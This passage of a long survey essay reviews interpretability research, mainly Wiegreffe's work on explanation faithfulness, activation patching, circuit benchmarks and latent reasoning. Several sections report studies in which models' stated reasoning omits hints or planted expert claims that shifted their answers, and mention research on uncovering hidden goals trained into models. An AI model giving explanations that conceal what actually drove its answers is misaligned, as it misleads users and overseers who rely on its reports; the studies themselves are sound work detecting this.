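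T5 passed both tests, but two unconnected mechanisms, one producing the answer and the other the rationale, could pass them too. Noise in a shared input can ruin both outputs even if nothing else connects them. Words like "friends" would also matter to any process that answers the hamburger question and to any that explains it. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the tested properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

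Wiegreffe goes further in her research statement, where she asks whether models use the same subsets of their parameters to predict and to explain, and describes the paper as "showing high parameter sharing between prediction and explanation". Both tests changed the input and observed the outputs, and the gradients measured sensitivity to input words, so neither test examined which parameters were used for each task. The paper showed an association between answers and rationales, which is compatible with extensive parameter sharing but doesn't establish it.

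Later work also found fault with the scoring. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, observe that the rationale most consistent with a prediction is one that simply restates it. An observer who reads "The answer is have fun" knows exactly what the model answered, so a good consistency score should rate that rationale highest, although it explains nothing. Existing scores, including the one from the T5 paper, didn't do this reliably. Chan and colleagues blame the general knowledge that the scoring models acquired in earlier training, which makes it hard to tell what the rationale contributed.

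### What human approval can measure

Much of the field's data for training and testing explanations comes from people. Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed 65 datasets of highlights, free-text rationales and more structured explanations. They note that researchers can measure plausibility, but not faithfulness, by how much a model's highlights overlap with human ones. They also recommend collecting several explanations for each item, since people can justify the same answer in different ways.

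Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, then asked whether a model could write the explanations instead. They gave GPT-3, a much larger model than T5, a few worked examples and a question with its correct answer, and had it explain the answer. When the researchers wrote the examples carefully themselves, crowdworkers preferred GPT-3's explanation 79 percent of the time and the one in CoS-E only 7 percent. They preferred GPT-3's explanations about as often as those in ECQA, a better set for the same questions.

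Explanations can be better than those in a poor dataset and still not be good, and all three judges accepted only 46 percent of GPT-3's explanations for the commonsense questions. But when GPT-3 wrote five explanations per question, 80 percent of the questions had at least one that all three accepted. So Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a filter on people's yes-or-no judgments to choose among the five. The filter chose an explanation that all three judges accepted for 60 percent of the questions, compared with 52 percent when they used the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability.

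This is a real improvement in acceptability, but the study did not measure faithfulness. It could not have done so, because GPT-3 was explaining answers that someone else had supplied. In another experiment, GPT-3 explained answers it would not have chosen just as well as those it would have. Wiegreffe and colleagues warned that such explanations could create unwarranted trust and advised against using them in real applications.

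GPT-4o showed the same ability in the 2025 study by Palta and colleagues, which had it argue for and against the same answers. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for "bedroom" by writing that a bedroom is a private space, and against it by writing that in many households a bedroom is a communal one. People who saw both arguments still rated right answers about 0.7 points lower on the five-point scale, while their ratings of wrong answers barely changed.

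In that study, "plausibility" means how likely an answer is, whereas elsewhere in Wiegreffe's work it describes an explanation. People and seventeen language models rated the same answers. An argument for a right answer lowered people's ratings but raised the models', which is a reason to be cautious about replacing human judges with models.

### Chain of thought and self-explanation

Wiegreffe had argued for more work on free-text explanations, and in her research statement she counts the rise of chain-of-thought prompting as vindication. In a chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, whereas the T5 model answered first and then wrote its rationale. Reasoning that comes first can influence the answer, so it is more likely to be faithful, but the model doesn't have to rely on it.

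Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman showed in 2023 that models often don't mention what influenced their answers. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text to the prompt that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted significantly, but their written reasoning didn't mention the suggestion. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how other researchers, working on Claude models, cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after such changes, it probably didn't depend on the written reasoning.

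*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that newer models trained to reason at length before responding are generally more faithful than others but "still not entirely faithful". One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with a different argument.

Explanations that a model writes after answering can be much worse. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) began multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong answer was right. Across 2,116 questions, this made three small open models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the study's four models mentioned the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent.

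Those explanations would badly mislead a reader about why the model answered as it did. The expert's opinion may still have played a part in producing the explanation, since a model could use a fact without naming it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This stretches the word "faithful", because an explanation that leaves out the main cause doesn't tell the reader what the model's answer depended on, even if everything it includes is accurate.

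Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models to see whether they used the expert's opinion when explaining. In one model, altering a direction in its internal activity that tracked the opinion strongly affected the explanation step, but altering a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of that effect. A fourth model passed the planned check on one measure, though the real and control changes differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments neither establish nor rule out a causal link. The T5 tests had no comparable control to distinguish a specific connection from a general disturbance.

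*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations of itself help other models predict its behaviour. They helped for every model in the study, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. Larger models explained themselves better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend with size among proprietary models.

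Wiegreffe wants faithful explanations to help people predict a system's successes and failures, so this result supports the explanations' practical value. It is weaker evidence that they describe the system's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong, would also help people predict its errors. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility as a third standard, separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Wiegreffe's statement defines a useful explanation as one that is both faithful and plausible, which makes it harder to describe an explanation that helps people without being faithful.

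Researchers also disagree about whether existing tests suit today's models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls self-explanations "questionably faithful" but objects to the usual tests of faithfulness. Many of these tests assume that a model always responds to the same input in the same way, but a chatbot can give different answers and reasons each time someone asks the same question. If its explanation changes after a researcher edits the prompt, the edit may not be the cause, and the researcher has to repeat the unedited prompt many times to find out.

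## 2023 to 2026: causal experiments inside large models

In the T5 tests, Wiegreffe and colleagues changed a model's input and compared its outputs, which couldn't show what happened inside the model. Wiegreffe's later experiments also change the model's internal activity. Researchers usually call such work mechanistic interpretability, but they also use the term for other things. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four meanings in *Mechanistic?*.

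In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability means explaining a network's behaviour by the causal mechanisms inside it. In the broad technical sense, it means any study of a network's internals. The term also has two cultural meanings: it can refer to whatever one particular community of researchers produces, or to all interpretability research.

Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 for work on image models, when most interpretability research in that field highlighted important pixels. Olah's circle turned to language models in 2021. Researchers in natural language processing had already been studying attention, single neurons and internal representations for years. The newcomers often worried about existential risk from AI, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods, but many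 then adopted the label because it attracted students and funding.

Saphra and Wiegreffe give several reasons to care about causes. Psychologists have found that people prefer explanations with causal mechanisms, and researchers can intervene on a neural network far more freely than on a brain. Earlier work had also shown problems with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Some probes seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. Even when a probe does find information, the network may not be using it.

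The narrow sense therefore requires more evidence than an inspection of the model's internals. An attention heatmap doesn't qualify on its own, and neither do the T5 tests. Some researchers also require a complete causal chain from input to output. The paper mostly clarifies how people use the word. Alma Mater's *Interpretability as the Inverse Machine Learning Pipeline*, a report on a talk that Wiegreffe gave in Cambridge in November 2025, states that the two authors advocate the narrow definition. That is a firmer position than they took in the paper, but Wiegreffe has since used the term in that sense.

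### How models answer multiple-choice questions

To get a multiple-choice question right, a model has to know the answer and also output the letter next to it. A low score doesn't show which of these went wrong. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, separated the two abilities with a task called Colors that requires no knowledge. A typical item reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and offers yellow, grey, blue and pink under the letters A to D. Every model they tested could answer "yellow" without the choices, so any mistakes made with the choices came from the format.

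The team put the right answer in each of the four positions and used three sets of labels: A/B/C/D, 1/2/3/4 and Q/Z/R/X. Many models were perfect or nearly perfect on Colors but far from perfect on two standard benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text). The team then looked inside the best model from each of three families: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

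Their main method, activation patching, transplants activity from one run of a model into another. For example, the corn question might have one version with "yellow" at A and another with it at B, both of which the model answers correctly. The researchers run the model on the B version and save its hidden states, the vectors that each layer outputs. They then run it on the A version, but replace the hidden state at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, with the saved one. The rest of the network runs as usual. If the model now answers B, the transplanted state carried enough information to determine the letter. They repeat this for every layer and average the results over many questions.

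They combined patching with vocabulary projection, which shows how a letter's score builds up from layer to layer. A model computes its final scores, called logits, from the last layer's hidden state h:

scores = W · LN(h)

LN rescales the vector, and the matrix W has one row for each vocabulary token. The researchers applied the same formula to hidden states from earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there.

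Olmo has 32 layers. On Colors, patching any layer before the 24th left the answer unchanged, but patching layer 24 switched it, an effect the team traced to a single attention head. In the projections, the right letter gained most of its score at layers 26 and 29, so the information that determined the letter was present a few layers before it showed up in the scores. At most four of the 32 heads in a layer noticeably affected the letters' scores. MLPs, the network's other main components, have about twice as many parameters as the attention components, but they raised all four letters' scores by similar amounts.

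When the answer choices had the unusual labels Q/Z/R/X, Olmo and Qwen first assigned some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. They switched to the right labels only at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. Layer 29 of Olmo also mattered when the team patched between prompts with different labels but the same answer position. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the label at that position.

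The patching results meet the narrow standard because changing the state at layer 24 changed the letter, so the letter depended on that state. The projections are weaker evidence, since they describe a state without showing that later layers use it that way.

On HellaSwag, too, layer 24 had the main effect when Olmo answered correctly, and the projections looked similar on all three datasets. But the two versions of each question differ only in the position of the answer, so patching between them can reveal how the model picks a letter but not how it works out the answer to, say, a physics question. The method also requires the model to get both versions right, so it can reveal little about errors. Even when Olmo was right on the harder datasets, the gaps between its scores for the four letters were smaller and more variable than on Colors.

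### Scoring a circuit

Other researchers try to find all the components behind a behaviour and the connections between them, which together are called a circuit. By 2025 there were many more methods for finding circuits, and each team tested its own in its own way. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Wiegreffe was one of the paper's 23 authors.

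To score a circuit, they run the model on a question but replace everything outside the circuit with activity from an altered version of that question. If the circuit does the work, the model should still favour the right answer. They define the circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is how strongly the model favours the right answer over the one that fits the altered question. N is the full network, C is the circuit and ∅ is an empty circuit, with everything replaced. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 0, the circuit recovers 3/4 = 0.75. If the empty circuit already scored 1, the same circuit would recover only (3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.67.

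The whole network would trivially score 1, so the evaluation must also account for circuit size. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them, and the team plots faithfulness against size. One overall score is the area under this curve, which is higher when a method finds components that help the model answer correctly. The other, circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. It is 0 if circuits of every size behave like the full model, and it rises when circuits do either better or worse than the model.

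The table gives this distance for Llama 3.1 8B, and lower numbers are better. In the names task, the model might read that Mary and John visited a shop and John gave an apple to someone, and it has to finish the sentence with "Mary". The colour questions are an extended version of Colors.

| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Colour questions | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
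| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Node attribution patching, several steps | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution patching, several steps | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching, which is much faster than patching everything in turn. Scoring connections (edges) worked better than scoring whole components (nodes). The multi-step edge version, called EAP-IG-inputs, did best on average across models, though the simpler version did at least as well on Llama's multiple-choice tasks. Information flow routes, which relies on vector similarity and doesn't intervene, did much worse. This gives some support to the causal standard, but the score is based on interventions, so it favours methods that use or approximate them.

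The other half of MIB tests whether some part of a model's activity represents an intermediate quantity. People who add 17 and 25 carry a one. If part of the model's activity represents that carried digit, replacing it with the corresponding activity from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The best method overall was distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the desired result to learn where to intervene. At Llama's best layer, its interventions produced the predicted answer 65 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the raw dimensions of the hidden state and 55 percent for sparse autoencoders, a popular way of splitting activity into more interpretable features. On multiple-choice questions, the team could often change the answer's position and its letter separately, which fits the suggestion about Olmo's layers 24 and 29.

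In 2019, "faithful" described a heatmap or a sentence that a person could read, but in MIB it describes a set of components that reproduces a model's behaviour on one task. A circuit could score 1 and still consist of thousands of connections that nobody understands. It would then be no more useful to the rejected job applicant than the record of activations.

### Two objections to circuit scores

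A year before MIB, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much such scores depend on the experimenter's choices. They re-examined a well-known circuit for the names task in GPT-2. Its discoverers had replaced the components outside the circuit with their average activity over similar sentences, and reported that the circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues tried other reasonable choices, such as replacing individual connections or using activity from one other sentence instead of an average. Some scores were then above 100 percent and others below 0.

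Even the order of averaging matters. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first puts the circuit at 100 percent of the model's score, although it matches the model on neither sentence. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average to 137.5. Miller and colleagues found large variation of this kind between real sentences.

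They conclude that the replacement method partly determines the task. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero also removes the model's tendency to produce a name at that point, so the circuit has to include whatever causes that tendency. Replacing it with averages over similar sentences preserves the tendency, so the circuit only has to select the right name. MIB fixes these choices in advance, which makes methods comparable but doesn't show that the choices are right. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the altered questions largely define the task. They also expected circuits found with the benchmark's own kind of replacement to score higher, and those circuits did.

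*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises the deeper problem that interpretability methods can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper cites such results for circuit discovery and other causal methods as well as for heatmaps and probes. Its title refers to a similar false finding from 2009, when neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions that seemed to respond, because the analysis hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons.

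Part of the trouble is that a large network may contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. Disabling one may therefore change nothing, and even by intervening inside the network, researchers can find incompatible circuits that fit equally well. Jain and Wallace had met a similar problem in 2019, when they found very different attention weights that gave the same prediction.

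The paper recommends running the same analysis on alternatives, such as a randomised copy of the network or a partly trained version, to see whether the real result stands out. MIB's random circuits are a different control, because they come from a trained network. The multiple-choice study came closer to the recommendation by projecting the states of partly trained versions of Olmo, where the gap between the letters' scores grew with training. Its result about layer 24 is also less open to these objections than a circuit is, because it establishes only that a particular state can determine the letter, not that it is the only pathway.

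### From behaviour back to training data

Developers usually collect data, train a model and then evaluate it. In the Cambridge talk, according to Alma Mater, Wiegreffe proposed that interpretability researchers work in reverse, starting with a behaviour that needs explaining and tracing it back through the model's internals and training to the data. The Colors task is a partial example. Olmo's base version went from near chance to near perfect on it between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, so developers could use it as an early check before running benchmarks that take more compute.

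Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, with Wiegreffe as a co-senior author, studied the link to data. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", it processes the name through many nonlinear layers. For some relations, a single linear formula nevertheless approximates the whole computation for nearly every subject:

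o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the hidden state at the subject's name in a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W and vector b are the same for every musician. To test the formula, the researchers use it to edit s so that the model should answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". They call the share of successful edits "causality". They also measure "faithfulness", which in this study means that the formula predicts the same word as the model.

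The team counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together in the training text. Causality correlated with the average count for a relation at r = 0.82. It was nearly perfect once that average passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B, and in the OLMo models it didn't matter when in training this happened. In one exception, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, although causality was only 44 percent and the pairs appeared together about 21 times on average, so the model must have had some other way of answering.

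The relationship was also strong enough to give rough estimates of how often an answer appeared in unseen training data. When a predictor fitted to OLMo was applied to GPT-J, 65 percent of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42 percent for a predictor based on the model's confidence and accuracy. Individual estimates could still be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the predictor estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

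According to the report of the talk, models "reliably" form linear structure once pairs of terms pass a threshold, which is given as an example of how data shape internal mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues more cautiously describe a correlation, and their thresholds are averages over whole relations in three models. The edits to s are causal evidence about what happens inside the model, but nobody changed the training data to see whether the linear structure changed too. The last step of the reversed pipeline therefore doesn't yet meet Wiegreffe's own standard.

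### Models that reason without words

Unlike chain-of-thought models, latent reasoning models feed their hidden states back in as the next input without turning them into words, which saves computation but leaves no text to inspect. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined two such designs, Coconut and CODI, built on small language models and given six latent steps per problem.

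On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all the latent steps. Models that reasoned in words needed 47 to 98 percent of their steps. Earlier researchers had attributed Coconut's success on these puzzles to a parallel search during the latent steps. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models on identical data, Coconut's advantage over answering immediately almost disappeared, so it probably came from the training.

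The models did need their latent steps for arithmetic. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. Projecting the latent states onto the vocabulary revealed 30, then 40, then 70, as a person would work it out. Across the models, the researchers found a complete correct solution in 65 to 93 percent of correctly answered problems and in 24 to 36 percent of wrongly answered ones. Solutions from other problems turned up only 2 to 8 percent of the time. The higher figures depend on using numbers from the question to fill gaps in the solution. Without that, the rate was 8 to 17 percent in three of the four models.

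They also devised a way to recover the steps without knowing the solution. They guessed what calculation a latent state represented, changed a number in the question, and checked whether the projected result changed accordingly. For the smaller Coconut model, this method verified a full chain of steps in 93 percent of correctly answered problems when only one of three checks per step had to succeed, and in 67 percent when all three did.

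These checks show that a latent state tracks a quantity, but not that the answer depends on it. A causal test would replace the state that encodes 30 with one that encodes 20 and check whether Carmen's total falls from 70 to 60. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say they don't claim that the model uses the recovered steps, which they call a "plausible hypothesis". Their abstract makes the stronger claim that current models "largely encode interpretable processes". *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) requires controls and causal tests before anyone interprets such patterns, but notes that interventions can also be compatible with several explanations.

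### What interpretability should enable

A finding can pass every causal test and still have no practical use. In the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and ten colleagues, including Wiegreffe, argue that the field should judge its work partly by what people can do with it. They call work actionable if its insights about a model "inform or guide *actions* toward non-interpretability objectives", such as better performance or safety. Actionability comes in degrees. Researchers might vaguely suggest that their results could help safety research, or they might specify a change to a model and show that it works.

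Work that aims to change a model's outputs should meet four criteria, one of which is mechanistic faithfulness. For example, researchers who claim to have found the component that compares items in a model's sorting procedure should be able to intervene on it and swap two chosen items. The method should also beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting or further training, generalise to other settings, and leave unrelated behaviour alone. Beating the alternatives may be hardest, since on one cited benchmark prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

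Orgad and colleagues list understandability as a separate criterion for explanations that people use when deciding whether to rely on a model, and call it "orthogonal to faithfulness". The criterion keeps Wiegreffe's distinction between the two standards but requires only that readers can follow an explanation, so a faithful explanation of a bad decision can meet it. They also call for experiments to test whether explanations improve people's decisions, whereas Wiegreffe's research statement had inferred usefulness from faithfulness and acceptability.

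In *In Defense of Curiosity*, David Bau (2025), who also worked on MIB, objects to a call for more pragmatic research. He tells the story of Venetian glassmaking and argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and say that exploratory work remains necessary. They want the field to keep track of practical results without requiring them from every paper.

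Bau was answering a call from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends choosing a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then a measurable task that stands in for it, such as uncovering a hidden goal that researchers have trained into a model. Curiosity can still drive a project, but researchers have to validate the results on the task. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives a reason that doesn't depend on usefulness, which is that researchers easily fool themselves and an objective task helps them find out what is true. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have planned their discoveries around expected benefits. Orgad and colleagues share Nanda's interest in tests outside the field but want to count improvements in performance as well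 as safety.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, also says its interpretability team increasingly works on real models. The team has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and the company says plain-language techniques can make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Because such translations are easy to read, it is even more important to check them against what the model computed.
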